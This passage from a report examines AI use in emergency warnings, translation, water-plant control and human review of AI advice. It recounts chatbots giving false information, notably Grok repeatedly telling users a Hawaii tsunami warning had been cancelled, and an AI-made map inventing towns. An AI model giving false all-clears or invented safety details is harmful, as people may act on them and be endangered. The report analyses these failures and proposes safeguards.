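One such case became known during Hurricane Isaias in October 2026. The day before landfall, forecasters thought the storm could come ashore anywhere from Mississippi to the western Florida Panhandle, according to Alabama Public Radio's *Alabama emergency manager urges residents not to use social media for updates* (2026). A county emergency manager in Alabama wanted local partners to focus on the risk to the county and asked a chatbot for help. The manager then published the resulting graphic, which showed where a "sting jet", a narrow band of very strong winds that descends inside some storms, might threaten the coast.

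The graphic was meteorologically wrong. A meteorologist in Alabama noticed and called Laura Myers, who directs the University of Alabama's Center for Advanced Public Safety. Myers told Grist that the AI "did what he wanted it to do". Grist does not name the county or the chatbot, specify what data the manager gave it, or report any harm. But residents outside the area marked on such a graphic could stay at home, and residents inside it could flee towards worse weather. A chatbot asked for a picture that makes people take a risk seriously will usually produce one, whether or not a wind forecast supports it.

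The National Weather Service had made a similar mistake in January 2026. Its office in Missoula, Montana, posted a wind forecast for Camas Prairie, Idaho, on a map that included two towns that do not exist. The forecast gave "Orangeotild" a 10% chance of high winds and showed "Whata Bod" missing the stronger gusts. Mellen reports in *‘Whata Bod’* that the agency said the office had used AI to create the base map on which it displayed the forecast.

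An image generator draws lettering that resembles place names, just as it draws lines that resemble rivers. Mapping software takes each name and its coordinates from a database, so it can misplace a town if the database is wrong, but it will not invent one. Nobody at the office caught the invented names before the post went out on a Saturday. The agency deleted the post on Monday, the day the *Washington Post* asked about it.

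Mellen reports no harm, and the expected winds were mild. A family that couldn't find its town on a tornado map, though, might assume the town was outside the danger area. People do act on maps, and during a California flood in 2017 an inaccurate one on Twitter caused an unnecessary mass evacuation, according to a government study cited in Grist's *Extreme weather is creating a perfect storm of misinformation*.

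### A false all-clear during a tsunami warning

The most dangerous of these failures came from chatbots that no emergency agency controlled. On 29 July 2025, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck off Russia's Pacific coast, and authorities issued a tsunami warning for Hawaii at 2:43 p.m. local time. Users of the social media site X who asked its built-in chatbot, Grok, repeatedly got the answer that the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center had cancelled the warning at 3:23 p.m. because data showed no significant waves, and that Hawaii was safe.

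According to The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information*, the center kept the warning in force until after 10:30 p.m., then downgraded it to an advisory. The first waves did not reach Hawaii until the evening, so no measurement there could have justified a cancellation at 3:23. Grok's answers cited sources incorrectly, but it is not known how the false time arose. Four minutes after one false answer, another user was correctly told that evacuations were under way, so two neighbours could have asked the same chatbot and made opposite decisions.

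Users also reported that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, gave false information about the warnings. One critic had requested the summary by adding "+ai" to a search. A Google spokesperson replied that Search updates quickly from new web content and that it now showed a dedicated alert for the event. X did not respond to a request for comment.

In both cases users noticed the errors and posted them. The tsunami caused no major damage, but if the waves had been larger, anyone who went back to the beach after a false all-clear could have drowned. Beaty (2025), in *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that*, describes AI-generated videos that exaggerated the danger by showing giant waves. They appeared within minutes of the alerts, and many drew millions of views.

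### What happens when a chatbot can't see the alerts

Fadurudeen (2026), in *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*, measured how often a chatbot gives such false reassurance. He recorded real NWS alerts in October 2026 and replayed them to test a weather assistant built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The test included 69 cases with an active alert and 32 from places with none. Some versions of the assistant received the alerts, and others received only the current weather. The "full instructions" in the table are the finished product's instructions, which include telling users plainly when there are no alerts and not inventing urgency.

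| What the assistant had | False reassurance during an alert | Any alarm with no alert | Moderate or stronger alarm with no alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts, full instructions | 0 of 66 | 0 of 32 | 0 of 32 |
| Alerts, basic instructions | 0 of 69 | 28 of 32 | 1 of 32 |
| No alerts | 26 of 69 | 31 of 32 | 15 of 32 |
| No alerts, told to admit this | 31 of 69 | 32 of 32 | 15 of 32 |

Access to the alerts eliminated false reassurance in this test. Instructing the model to state that it had no access to them did not help. Only 12 of 69 answers included that statement, and 31 still described calm conditions or said there was no immediate threat. None of the 57 false reassurances stated outright that there was no alert, which makes them harder to filter. Fadurudeen's automatic search for reassuring phrases found only four of them.

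The alerts alone did not eliminate false alarms, though nearly all those that remained were minor. Adding only the sentence about places without alerts to the basic instructions cut false alarms from 28 to 10.

The finished product had other faults. Its first row is missing three alert cases for which the assistant returned no guidance, probably because the answers exceeded a length limit. It also did not check whether an alert was real or a test. All ten "tsunami" cases in an early version of the data were test messages.

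The study is small, and Fadurudeen built the assistant and graded the answers alone. A first pass counted six of the finished product's answers as false reassurance, but the grading rules then changed, and none of the six counted under the final rules. The data contain almost no tornado, hurricane or fire alerts, and none at the highest severity. The exact rates may not hold elsewhere, but the difference between the results with and without the alerts is too large for the grading to explain.

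### Translated warnings

An LLM can translate an English warning in seconds for people who don't read English. But it could turn "leave now" into "be ready to leave", and an officer who doesn't speak the language would not notice.

Good figures on how often this happens are hard to find. *CrisiLangs* (2026) trained one model to write warnings in five languages. One native speaker per language compared three candidate messages for each of 50 events per version of the model. These comparisons don't show whether the preferred message was safe to send, and with one judge per language, nobody can tell whether another speaker would have agreed.

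University of Texas researchers building a multilingual emergency chatbot with the city of Austin describe accuracy as a frequent problem, but Texas Connect's *AI to the rescue?* (2025) gives no error rate. The AI had trouble with regional variations and with words that have no English equivalent. The team translated messages into English and back into the original language. An officer could check a translation the same way, but a wrong word may turn back into the right English one, hiding the error, and a correct translation may come back garbled.

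Templates approved in advance avoid most of this risk. An agency writes a complete message for each common hazard and action, professional translators put it into each local language, and software inserts the place and time during the emergency. Ten hazards, two actions and six languages make 120 short messages, which translators can check in a quiet month. Place names stay as they appear on road signs. When officials urged tourists to leave Orange Beach, Alabama, during Isaias, a Spanish translation might have turned the city's name into "Playa Naranja".

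Standard wording works well in English too. In *The Complete Message is the Best Message*, Sutton, Olson and colleagues (2025) tested messages about five hazards, including chemical releases and heavy snow. People who read a standardised message understood and believed it more, and felt more able to act on it, than people who read one in the usual style, even when that message was complete. The experiment involved no real emergency, so it doesn't show how many people would leave in one.

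In some languages, inserting a place name into a template changes the words around it, so a separate line such as "Place: Orange Beach" is safer than a name in mid-sentence. Templates work least well for unusual events, because no agency will have one for every combination of flood, gas leak and closed bridge. For these events, an LLM can draft the translation and a qualified speaker on call can check it. If nobody is available, the agency can send the closest template and add the details in English.

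### Public trust in AI-written alerts

Whether people will trust alerts written by AI is still unclear. The Texas team ran AI-written and human-written advertisements about emergency preparedness on Facebook in February 2025. The AI versions caused more concern, and readers often found them more credible. The human versions made people feel safer, which could make them less likely to prepare. But an advertisement about winter weather is very different from an evacuation order, and readers may not have known which messages came from AI.

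Ginny Katz, whose consultancy helps disaster officials use technology, told Grist that AI-generated content doesn't feel authentic. Errors may affect trust more than authorship does. *To Run or Not to Run*, a plan for an experiment with 420 people, predicts that a mistake in an AI alert will reduce trust more than the same mistake in an alert written by a person.

If alerts are easier to write, agencies could also send more of them. Sutton warns that frequent or irrelevant alerts can lead people to switch off all alerts. Someone who does that in one state will also miss a wildfire alert while travelling in another.

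### Safeguards for official messages

The details that would do the most harm if wrong should come from official data, in fields the LLM can't change. The officer selects the hazard and the action and marks the area on a map. Software then fills in the agency's name, the places inside the area, the time of issue and the expiry time, and the LLM writes only the words that connect them. Before release, the software compares each locked field with the incident record and blocks the message if a field has changed or a placeholder is still unfilled. This check would have blocked the San Juan revision, which contained "[location]". It can't detect that the officer marked the wrong area, because every field would still match the area marked.

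When an alert has no target area, the software should hold it and ask the officer for one instead of defaulting to the whole county. Holding an alert is also dangerous, because people near a fire would get no warning. The officer needs to see the problem at once, along with the number of phones the message would reach, and must be able to draw the area or deliberately send the alert county-wide.

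Maps need the same treatment. Mapping software should draw the boundaries, roads and place names, and the forecast should come directly from the agency's data. An LLM can suggest a title, but it doesn't need to draw or edit the map.

A named official should compare the place, action and times in each message with the incident record before releasing it. Reviewers still overlook errors, especially in well-written drafts, so this review can't replace the software checks.

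### Safeguards for answers to the public

A chatbot that answers questions about a current danger has to get its facts from the authority that issued the warning. Ordinary code can request the active alerts for the user's location, discard test messages, and record when the authority issued each alert, when it expires and when the software last checked. The assistant then has three possible replies:

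- There is an active alert, followed by the authority's own instructions and the time of issue.
- The software found no alert at 3:40 p.m.
- The software could not check, followed by the official website or telephone number.

Fadurudeen recommends keeping the second and third replies apart, because a failed connection can otherwise look like good news. Old information can also be falsely reassuring. During Isaias, Mobile County's emergency manager warned Alabama Public Radio's listeners that a social media post might be 12 hours old. An assistant should therefore refuse to describe the current danger once its data pass an age limit, perhaps two minutes for a tsunami warning and an hour for a heat warning.

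An AI system should give an all-clear only when the issuing authority has cancelled the warning. Under that rule, Grok could not have given its users one at 3:23 p.m., whatever other websites claimed. Even an up-to-date "no alert found" reply can mislead people, because a flood may arrive before the warning. That reply should therefore tell people to move to safety if they see water rising, without waiting for an alert.

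An emergency agency can build these rules into its own assistant but can't impose them on X or Google. It can still keep its alert feed accurate and easy for companies' software to read, and publicly correct false answers when they spread.

### How much delay a check is worth

Checking an alert takes time, and the fastest hazards leave little. Suppose a faulty alert delays its recipients' response by 20 minutes, roughly the time Los Angeles took to send a correct one. If a check delays every alert by two minutes, it saves time overall only if it prevents a faulty alert in more than 2 / 20 = 10% of cases. For a 30-second check, the threshold is 2.5%. This calculation leaves out the people who received the alert by mistake and the damage to later alerts, both of which favour checking. It also counts every minute equally, although the first two may matter most when a hazard is already close.

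Automatic checks take a second or two, so they are worth running on every message. For the fastest hazards, a template with locked fields and one official's approval is probably best, because there is no new text to read. When there are hours to spare, an LLM can draft a more detailed message and a second person can read it. If the San Juan River's rise took 36 hours, the water rose by an average of about 3.5 inches an hour. At that rate, it would have risen about a tenth of an inch during a two-minute check, though it probably rose much faster at times.

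Shortening the message is a poor way to save time. Sutton notes that 90-character alerts have delayed action because they leave out so much that people go looking for the rest. A better way is to prepare the correction in advance, with blank fields for the place and time, so that withdrawing a false alert takes two minutes instead of 38.

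## Automatic control of water, waste and industrial plants

A pump responds to a command immediately, whereas an evacuation order depends on people to carry it out. Operational technology (OT) means the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps, valves and dams. Much of it already works automatically on fixed rules, such as starting a pump when a tank reaches a certain level. Companies now want AI to choose some of the settings or recommend them to operators. A bad setting can send poorly disinfected water to a town, or sewage into a river, before anyone outside the plant knows.

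### From the sensor to the office network

Engineers often describe a plant's computers with the Purdue Model, which sorts them into levels by their distance from the physical process. The AI uses in the table come from *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cyber security agencies, wrote this guidance with seven other agencies from the US, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK.

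| Level | What it contains | Typical use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, pumps, valves | Supplies data for training models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small predictive models that detect anomalies or keep a process in a safe state |
| 2 | Control screens and supervision of one process | Predictive models that warn of equipment faults |
| 3 | Systems for the whole site, such as the archive of readings | Maintenance forecasts and recommendations to operators |
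| 4–5 | Business networks | LLMs and AI agents for reports, workflow and data analysis |

LLMs usually work at the top level of the control system, sometimes on data copied out of the control network. An LLM there can write a misleading report, but it can't open a valve unless somebody connects it to the lower levels.

### Advice and control

The French company Veolia uses AI both to advise operators and to change settings. Its Talk to My Plant system lets operators ask about a plant in ordinary language and get recommendations from LLMs made by Mistral. Stock reports in *The Intelligent Ecosystem*, Veolia's own account, that the company is testing the system at twelve sites and eventually wants plants to perform "autonomous actions under human supervision". Stock gives no figures for how often the answers are right.

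Veolia also uses a predictive AI system at many of its French wastewater plants. The system calculates set points, which are target values for a plant's ordinary controllers, and sends them without waiting for an operator.

An operator has a chance to notice an AI system's error before any equipment moves if the system only gives advice, but may first learn of the error from its result if the system controls the plant. Even then, sending a set point is safer than commanding a valve directly, because the local controller can reject a target outside its limits.

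### What the cyber agencies advise

The agencies use "safety" to mean freedom from conditions that can kill or injure people or damage equipment or the environment, leaving out bias and other ethical questions. Several of the risks they list also arise in forecasting and call handling, such as poor data, drift (a loss of accuracy as conditions change) and false alarms that distract staff. Others matter more in a plant. An AI system may respond too slowly for a process with strict timing, and connecting it can give attackers a new way in. Attackers can also manipulate an AI system's inputs to get past its safety measures.

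The agencies' firmest statement is that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology (OT), because AI can hallucinate. They do not rule out AI control altogether, but they advise operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, since problems can escalate before anyone notices.

CISA and ASD's ACSC advise plants to list every AI component, log its inputs and outputs, and give it its own identity in the logs so that investigators can tell its actions from a person's. Staff should define the limits of safe operation beforehand. Recommendations from an advisory system can go through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. If AI changes the control logic, engineers should add points where a person has to step in, triggered, for example, by a safety threshold or a reading from another sensor. Data should preferably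 flow out of the control network to the AI, without giving the AI a permanent way back in.

Adding AI creates new ways for a plant to fail, so plants need fail-safes, mechanisms that put a system into a safe state when part of it fails. These include a written procedure for bypassing or replacing the AI, and a performance threshold below which control returns to ordinary automation or to staff. Buyers should ask suppliers whether the AI works without a constant internet connection and whether the plant can switch it off.

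All of this is voluntary, and the agencies let each plant set most of the numbers. Their worked example, a fictional AI system that predicts generator failures, shows how easily safety targets stay vague. The targets are 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, but false alarms need only be "rare". The example lists only one risk, replacing equipment too early, and omits the opposite error, a generator that fails without warning.

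### A wrong chlorine dose

Suppose a waterworks adds 2.0 milligrams of chlorine to each litre of water. Impurities use up 1.0 mg, so 1.0 mg/L remains when the water leaves the plant. Staff want to keep this remainder, called the residual, at 1.0 mg/L and never below 0.5 mg/L, because too little chlorine lets germs survive. An LLM reads the plant's data every few minutes and recommends a dose.

One day the chlorine analyser develops a fault and shows a residual of 1.8 mg/L when the true value is 1.0. The LLM recommends cutting the dose from 2.0 to 1.2 mg/L, which would leave a true residual of only 0.2. The LLM's reasoning is sound, and an ordinary controller with the same reading would make the same mistake. LLMs also make errors of their own. On another day the analyser works correctly, but the LLM misplaces a decimal point and recommends a dose of 20 mg/L instead of 2.0.

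| Safeguard | False reading: 1.2 mg/L requested | Misplaced decimal: 20 mg/L requested |
|---|---|---|
| Dose must be between 1.0 and 4.0 mg/L | Passes | Blocked |
| Dose may change by at most 0.2 mg/L per hour | Delayed | Delayed |
| Second analyser must agree within 0.3 mg/L | Blocked, if the second one works | Passes |
| Operator must approve | Blocked only if the operator doubts the reading | Probably blocked |
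| Independent shutdown if the residual is below 0.5 or above 4.0 mg/L | Triggers at 0.5 | Triggers at 4.0 |

The range limit has to be wide because the amount of chlorine the water uses up varies. After heavy rain, impurities might use up 2.5 mg/L, and the right dose would be 3.5 mg/L. The range must also allow 1.2 mg/L, which is the right dose on some other days. The software should reject a request for 20 mg/L rather than trim it to the maximum of 4.0. Trimming it would raise the residual to 3.0 mg/L, which is three times the target but still too low to trigger the shutdown.

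The limit on the rate of change gives staff time to respond. With the false reading, the true residual takes two and a half hours to fall to 0.5. But the limit also slows correct changes. If the rain raises the dose needed from 2.0 to 3.5, the plant takes seven and a half hours to reach that dose, and the residual is below the minimum for the first five. Engineers could allow faster increases than cuts if they judge that a short excess of chlorine does less harm than a short shortage, but a mistaken increase would then also take effect faster.

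If two analysers disagree, the readings show that there is a fault but not which analyser has it, so the software should hold the dose and request a hand test. If staff calibrated both analysers with the same bad solution, the analysers will agree on the wrong value. An estimate that software inserted to fill a gap in the record must not count as a second reading. A second analyser also won't catch the misplaced decimal, because that error occurs after both instruments have measured correctly.

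An operator will probably question a tenfold increase, but the cut to 1.2 looks sensible beside a reading of 1.8, and people tend to accept such suggestions. An alert operator might still ask why the residual nearly doubled when neither the dose nor the water had changed. The approval screen could help by showing the dose, the flow and the last hand test next to the recommendation.

The independent shutdown has its own analyser and a simple controller with no AI, on a network that the LLM can't reach. For an overdose, it should stop the chlorine pump. That would make an underdose worse, so for an underdose it has to stop water leaving the plant while storage tanks supply the town. It can't detect a fault in its own analyser, and it doesn't respond to a residual that stays at 0.6 for a week. It also can't recall water that has already left, and it can't keep the plant closed for long, because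 hospitals and fire crews need water.

### Why protective functions need a stated failure rate

Engineers call the shutdown a safety function. Functional safety is the part of a plant's overall safety that depends on such functions working correctly when needed. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) explains that each function has to meet a safety integrity level (SIL), which is based on how likely the function is to fail when called on.

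The required failure rates can be extremely low. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railways, equates the highest safety integrity level (SIL 4) with one failure in 100,000 years and notes that AI models typically aim for 80–99% accuracy. Accuracy per decision and failures per year are different measures, but a model that is 99% accurate and makes one safety decision an hour will be wrong about once every four days.

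Even a more accurate model would need tests to demonstrate its accuracy. Suppose the target is at most one failure in 1,000 demands. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 demands in a row without a failure, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. If the plant needs the function once a month, that would take about 250 years. Simulation is faster, but its results hold only if the simulated emergencies resemble real ones. A new model version would also need new tests.

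Conventional software faces the same problem of rare failures. Khlaaf writes that engineers usually address it by using more rigorous development methods as the required level rises. They specify exactly what the program must do and check the code against that specification. A neural network learns its behaviour from data, so it has no such specification to check against. *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024), India's edition of a technical report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, adds that training a model to handle one risk can weaken its handling of another. It concludes that statistical tests can give a confidence interval for a model's error rate but not a guaranteed upper bound.

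LLMs are even harder to test. Their answers vary, so passing a test once doesn't guarantee passing it again. An engineer can check every case for the shutdown controller in the chlorine example because it only compares one number with two limits.

### The international standards

The ISO/IEC technical report TR 5469 notes that established functional safety standards don't cover AI and that some forbid it. The report sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing standards are enough for Class I, while Class II needs additional methods. For Class III, the experts knew of no adequate method when they wrote the report. They expect deep learning models to fall into Class II or III, and an LLM would probably be in Class III.

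The report also considers how the AI is used, and accepts Class III technology only if the AI is not part of a safety function and is separated well enough to have no effect on one. The LLM that recommends chlorine doses might not qualify, even though the shutdown is independent, because the LLM's mistakes can trigger the shutdown more often. A shutdown that fails once in 1,000 demands will fail about once in 1,000 years if the plant needs it once a year, but about once in 20 years if bad recommendations trigger it 50 times a year. A plant therefore has to count how often the AI sets off its protections and treat a rise as a fault, even if the protections worked every time.

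For AI in safety-related systems, the Bureau of Indian Standards lists three kinds of design: a simpler non-AI controller that takes over when a monitor detects trouble, limits that confine the AI to safe actions, and several models whose outputs the system compares. It recommends varying the data, teams and technology behind the models to keep them from sharing errors.

ISO and IEC are turning this advice into a technical specification, TS 22440. BSI, the British standards body, says it is needed because gaps in existing standards make it hard for industries to adopt AI. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a German project notice, Part 1 will set requirements for AI inside a safety function, for non-AI functions that guard an AI system, and for AI that helps engineers develop safety functions. The comment period for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI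 systems — Part 3*, a draft with examples, closed on 11 April 2026.

### LLM agents at the sewer pumps

In *From Rule-based to Agentic*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed recent test of LLMs in water control. They simulated a sewer system in eastern China that carries both rainwater and sewage and overflows in heavy rain. Its seven pumps currently start when the water in a storage tank reaches a fixed level, which is often too late. In the simulation, one LLM agent read official weather warnings, and another decided whether to start pumping early and which pumps to use.

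The agents never had complete control. The old rules stayed in force until one hour before the forecast rain. After that, the software followed the LLM's advice only if the rain was increasing or the water was already high, and only if the proposed action fitted the plant's specifications. Otherwise, it went back to the old rules.

Across ten real storms from 2015 and 2016, the agents reduced flooding and overflow by 69% to 91% compared with the fixed rules. The total fell from 1.17 million cubic metres to 0.26 million. Model predictive control, a conventional method that repeatedly simulates the sewers and searches for the best pump settings, reduced it to 0.17 million. The agents came close to this result even though the conventional method had perfect rain forecasts and readings from every point in the network, which no real city has.

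The test doesn't show how much of the gain came from the LLM. All ten storms came with an official warning, which the old rules did not use. A simple rule that starts the pumps an hour before a forecast storm might have achieved much of the same improvement, but the test did not include one. Tian and colleagues also replaced words in the LLMs' instructions with synonyms, which changed the results. Even for the steadiest of the four models, the standard deviation was 4.8% of the average. That much variation may be tolerable for a pump schedule, but a safety function shouldn't depend on such small changes in wording.

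*Neuro-Agentic Control* (2026) restricts the LLM even more. In a water treatment setting, its LLM can propose only how much water to drain from a tank and for how long. The software estimates each proposal's effect before using it. An engineer can check these two numbers much more easily than a free-text instruction.

### AI control at 164 wastewater plants

The evidence from real plants concerns predictive AI. Abitbol, Aghion and colleagues (2026), in *Green AI in Industry*, studied Veolia's set-point system, made by Purecontrol, at 164 French wastewater plants. It controls the blowers that supply air to the bacteria breaking down the pollution. Too little air risks breaking the discharge limits, and too much wastes electricity. The old controllers reacted to current readings, while the AI forecasts how much pollution will arrive.

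Under full AI control, electricity use fell by 5.4%, at the bottom of the 5–15% range that Stock gives for what appears to be the same system. Water quality did not decline, and the odds of meeting the limit for ammonium, a pollutant from sewage, rose by about 79%. A plant that had met the limit 90% of the time would then meet it about 94% of the time. The improvement was greatest when ammonium was high, which is when a plant is most likely to break its limit. In intense rain, the AI raised the air supply faster than the old controllers and lowered it sooner afterwards.

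The AI was off 42% of the time after installation. Plant managers had withdrawn permission in 46% of the interrupted hours that Abitbol and colleagues classified, Purecontrol's staff had taken over in 24%, and the connection had failed in the remaining 30%. If people switched the AI off when a plant was already in trouble, the hours under AI control would look better than they should. Excluding weeks with many such interruptions reduced the estimated electricity saving from 5.4% to 4.4%. When the AI stopped, control went back to fixed thresholds and the plants kept running, so this fallback was in regular use.

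### Overstretched staff

Supporters of AI control can argue that the alternative is often a tired or inexperienced person. Wastewater Digest's *Operators are building trust in machine learning recommendations at wastewater plants* describes experienced operators retiring faster than new staff can learn what they know. A person covering several sites may miss a rising tank level, while an AI system with strict limits monitors every reading all night, and its mistakes stay within those limits.

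The French results support part of this argument by showing that AI with a narrow task and a working fallback can do better than fixed rules, including in heavy rain. But the AI replaced automatic controllers, so the study doesn't show that AI is safer than an attentive operator or a well-staffed plant. The study's models also forecast numbers and wrote no text, so its results aren't evidence that an LLM would be reliable.

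Utilities are mostly trying AI as an adviser first. Wastewater Digest's *Stantec to lead WRF project applying AI to wastewater operations* reports a 31-month project with two US utilities to give operators real-time guidance. Aquatech's *Knowledge twin improves treatment efficiency* reports that Balibago Waterworks, a utility in the Philippines, tried a generative AI assistant for nine months and then signed a three-year contract for wider use. The contract suggests that the utility was satisfied, but this is weaker evidence than a count of the assistant's wrong answers.

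At a utility short of staff, AI control is best suited to tasks like aeration, where a wrong setting does harm slowly, sensors show the result, and the old controller can take over at any time. Disinfection is a poor place to start, because people may drink the water before anyone finds a mistake.

### Keeping people able to take over

The cyber agencies warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, and new operators may never acquire them. The French study offers a little evidence on this loss of skills. Plants used 2.8% more electricity when the AI was installed but switched off than before installation, which could mean that staff had become less attentive or less skilled. The increase was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for periods when people had deliberately turned the AI off. Electricity use is also a poor measure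 of whether someone could run the plant by hand in a flood, especially as ordinary automation took over when the AI was off.

CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend training staff to check AI outputs against other evidence, such as a separate temperature or vibration sensor or their own senses. A waterworks could also have each operator run one shift a month with the AI off, testing the water by hand and setting the dose. These shifts would be somewhat less efficient, and a supervisor should be present in case the operator makes a mistake. Operators would also learn whether the written instructions still match the equipment.

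Managers should time these exercises. In the chlorine example, the rate limit gives staff two and a half hours before the water becomes unsafe. If an on-call operator needs 40 minutes to arrive, 20 to test the water and 30 to correct the dose, the plant has an hour to spare, provided an alarm goes off at the start. Without the rate limit, the dose would drop at once, the operator would arrive too late, and the plant would depend entirely on the shutdown.

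## What human review catches and what it misses

Agencies that adopt AI usually promise that a person will make the final decision. EPA leaves enforcement decisions to its inspectors, hurricane specialists issue the official US forecast, and call-takers in Onondaga County write the messages that go to emergency crews. These are all forms of human review, in which a person checks an AI output before or after it takes effect. This protects the public only if the reviewer can notice an error and is free to act on it.

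### What a reviewer needs

Reviewers can catch an error only if it conflicts with something they know or can look up. A duty officer who reads "PM2.5 averaged 21 today" can't tell that software filled in missing readings for four smoky hours. To catch the error, the officer needs to see the raw readings or call the next county, since a second summary from the same model is not independent information.

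The reviewer also has to know the subject, which a course on how LLMs fail doesn't teach. During Hurricane Isaias, an emergency manager didn't notice the wrong wind graphic, and it took a meteorologist to see the mistake.

Reviewers need time to catch even obvious errors. Anyone who spent a minute checking the Idaho forecast against a real map could have noticed its two invented towns. Reading a 360-character alert takes perhaps 20 seconds, but comparing its place names, times and instructions with the incident record may take two minutes. An officer with ten alerts waiting will probably read them all without checking any against the record.

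Finding an error doesn't help if the reviewer can't stop the message. A dispatcher who must find a supervisor before overruling the software, or who gets a poor appraisal for slowing the queue, will overrule it less often. The reviewer also needs an alternative to the software's message. If rejecting a doubtful fire alert means sending no alert, most officers would send it, so the office should have a template ready for a replacement.

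### Approval, supervision and review afterwards

Approval before action means that nothing happens until a person agrees. For example, an officer may have to sign each alert before it goes out. The officer can stop any error they notice, but the check delays every alert, and none go out if the officer is away.

With supervision, the AI acts on its own while a person watches and can intervene. This suits continuous processes such as pump control, where operators can't approve every adjustment. It works only if the supervisor can notice a problem, decide what to do and act before harm occurs. A plant operator may have hours to correct a slow change in a chlorine dose, but someone watching a bot handle dozens of calls has seconds to interrupt a wrong answer.

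Reviewing a call afterwards is too late to help a caller the bot misdirected. But the reviewer has time to listen to the whole recording, and can find patterns across a batch of recordings that wouldn't be apparent from a single call.

Automation bias takes two forms, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In aviation and monitoring tasks, people act on wrong advice from automated systems, and they also overlook problems that the system fails to flag. An officer who approves drafts is mainly at risk of accepting wrong advice, while a supervisor waiting for an alarm is mainly at risk of overlooking a problem when no alarm comes. Most of the experimental evidence concerns wrong advice, so much less is known about how often supervisors miss unflagged problems.

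### Experiments with LLM advice

The most useful recent experiments tested physicians. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on using LLMs and checking their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from written descriptions and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the six patients. This group put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the group with error-free advice. It also scored lower on diagnostic reasoning, with 73.3% compared with 84.9% for the other group.

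These averages understate the effect, because half of the advice in the first group was sound. If those physicians matched the other group on the three cases with sound advice, they got about 62% right on the three with planted errors (2 × 76.1 − 90.5 = 61.7). They resisted many of the errors, but far from all. Every physician could use ChatGPT, so the trial doesn't show whether wrong advice was worse than none.

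Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested whether explanations help reviewers. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 real cases with scans. One group worked without AI, and the others saw GPT-4's advice in one of three formats, with its natural errors kept. The ranges in the table reflect whether the explanation itself was right or wrong.

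| Format of the advice | GPT-4 correct | Followed when correct | Followed when wrong | Gain over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% | 5.0 points (may be chance) |
| Five possible diagnoses, most likely first | 65% (first on the list) | 75–88% | 63–80% | 2.5 points (may be chance) |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% | 12.2 points |

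Step-by-step reasoning gave the best results, but the table suggests that it did little to expose errors. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis about as often with the reasoning as with no explanation. They also followed a correct diagnosis 94% of the time when the reasoning behind it was wrong, so many can't have been checking the steps closely. Part of the gain came from GPT-4 being right more often when it reasoned step by step. The format still had an advantage when Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for this, but not when they compared only cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format.

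The list of five did the most harm. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list looks complete and discourages people from thinking of anything else. An emergency manager who sees "five counties likely to flood" may likewise never consider a sixth.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested warnings in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with planted errors on three of six patients. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each piece of advice, a score and a traffic light based on the average rating from three other LLMs. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit is probably real but could be small.

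The traffic light might work less well in an office than in the study. The researchers chose which errors to plant, and other LLMs can probably spot those more easily than errors they would make themselves. Since different models make many of the same errors, some wrong drafts would get a green light, and a reviewer would check them less carefully than if there were no light.

### How far the results apply to emergency work

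A physician with a case description is in some ways like a duty officer with a briefing. Both are trained, and both must use incomplete facts to choose between a few explanations. Radiologists judging an AI's account of a scan are in a similar position to analysts judging its account of a satellite image. But the physicians in Pakistan had about 12 minutes per patient, and no real patient could come to harm. None of the experiments involved a hazard warning or an environmental inspection.

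Errors were also much more common than they should be in a tool an agency relies on. The advice was wrong for half of the patients in the planted-error groups, and for at least a fifth in the radiology study. Reviewers who find one bad draft in 25 have less reason to stay alert and may catch a smaller share of the errors.

An older experiment shows that a tool's good record can mislead the people who check it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figure fell from 82% to 46%. Staff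 at a warning office are in much the same position if their tool works well for six months before its first serious mistake.

Other studies found much less bias. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample. In 38 of 560 assessments (7%), they abandoned a correct judgement after wrong AI advice, and in 29 they corrected an error after correct advice. Time pressure didn't make them abandon correct judgements more often, but when they did, their estimates were further off. That is a bad sign for emergency work, where decisions often depend on whether a number is above or below a threshold and by how much.

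*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) offers one reason for the differences. Several of the studies that found automation bias used paid online participants with no stake in the task. Among studies in which experts did something close to their real job, three found much weaker evidence of the bias and four found none. The physician trials show that experts can also have this bias, but results from paid online participants probably overstate the problem in a professional control room.

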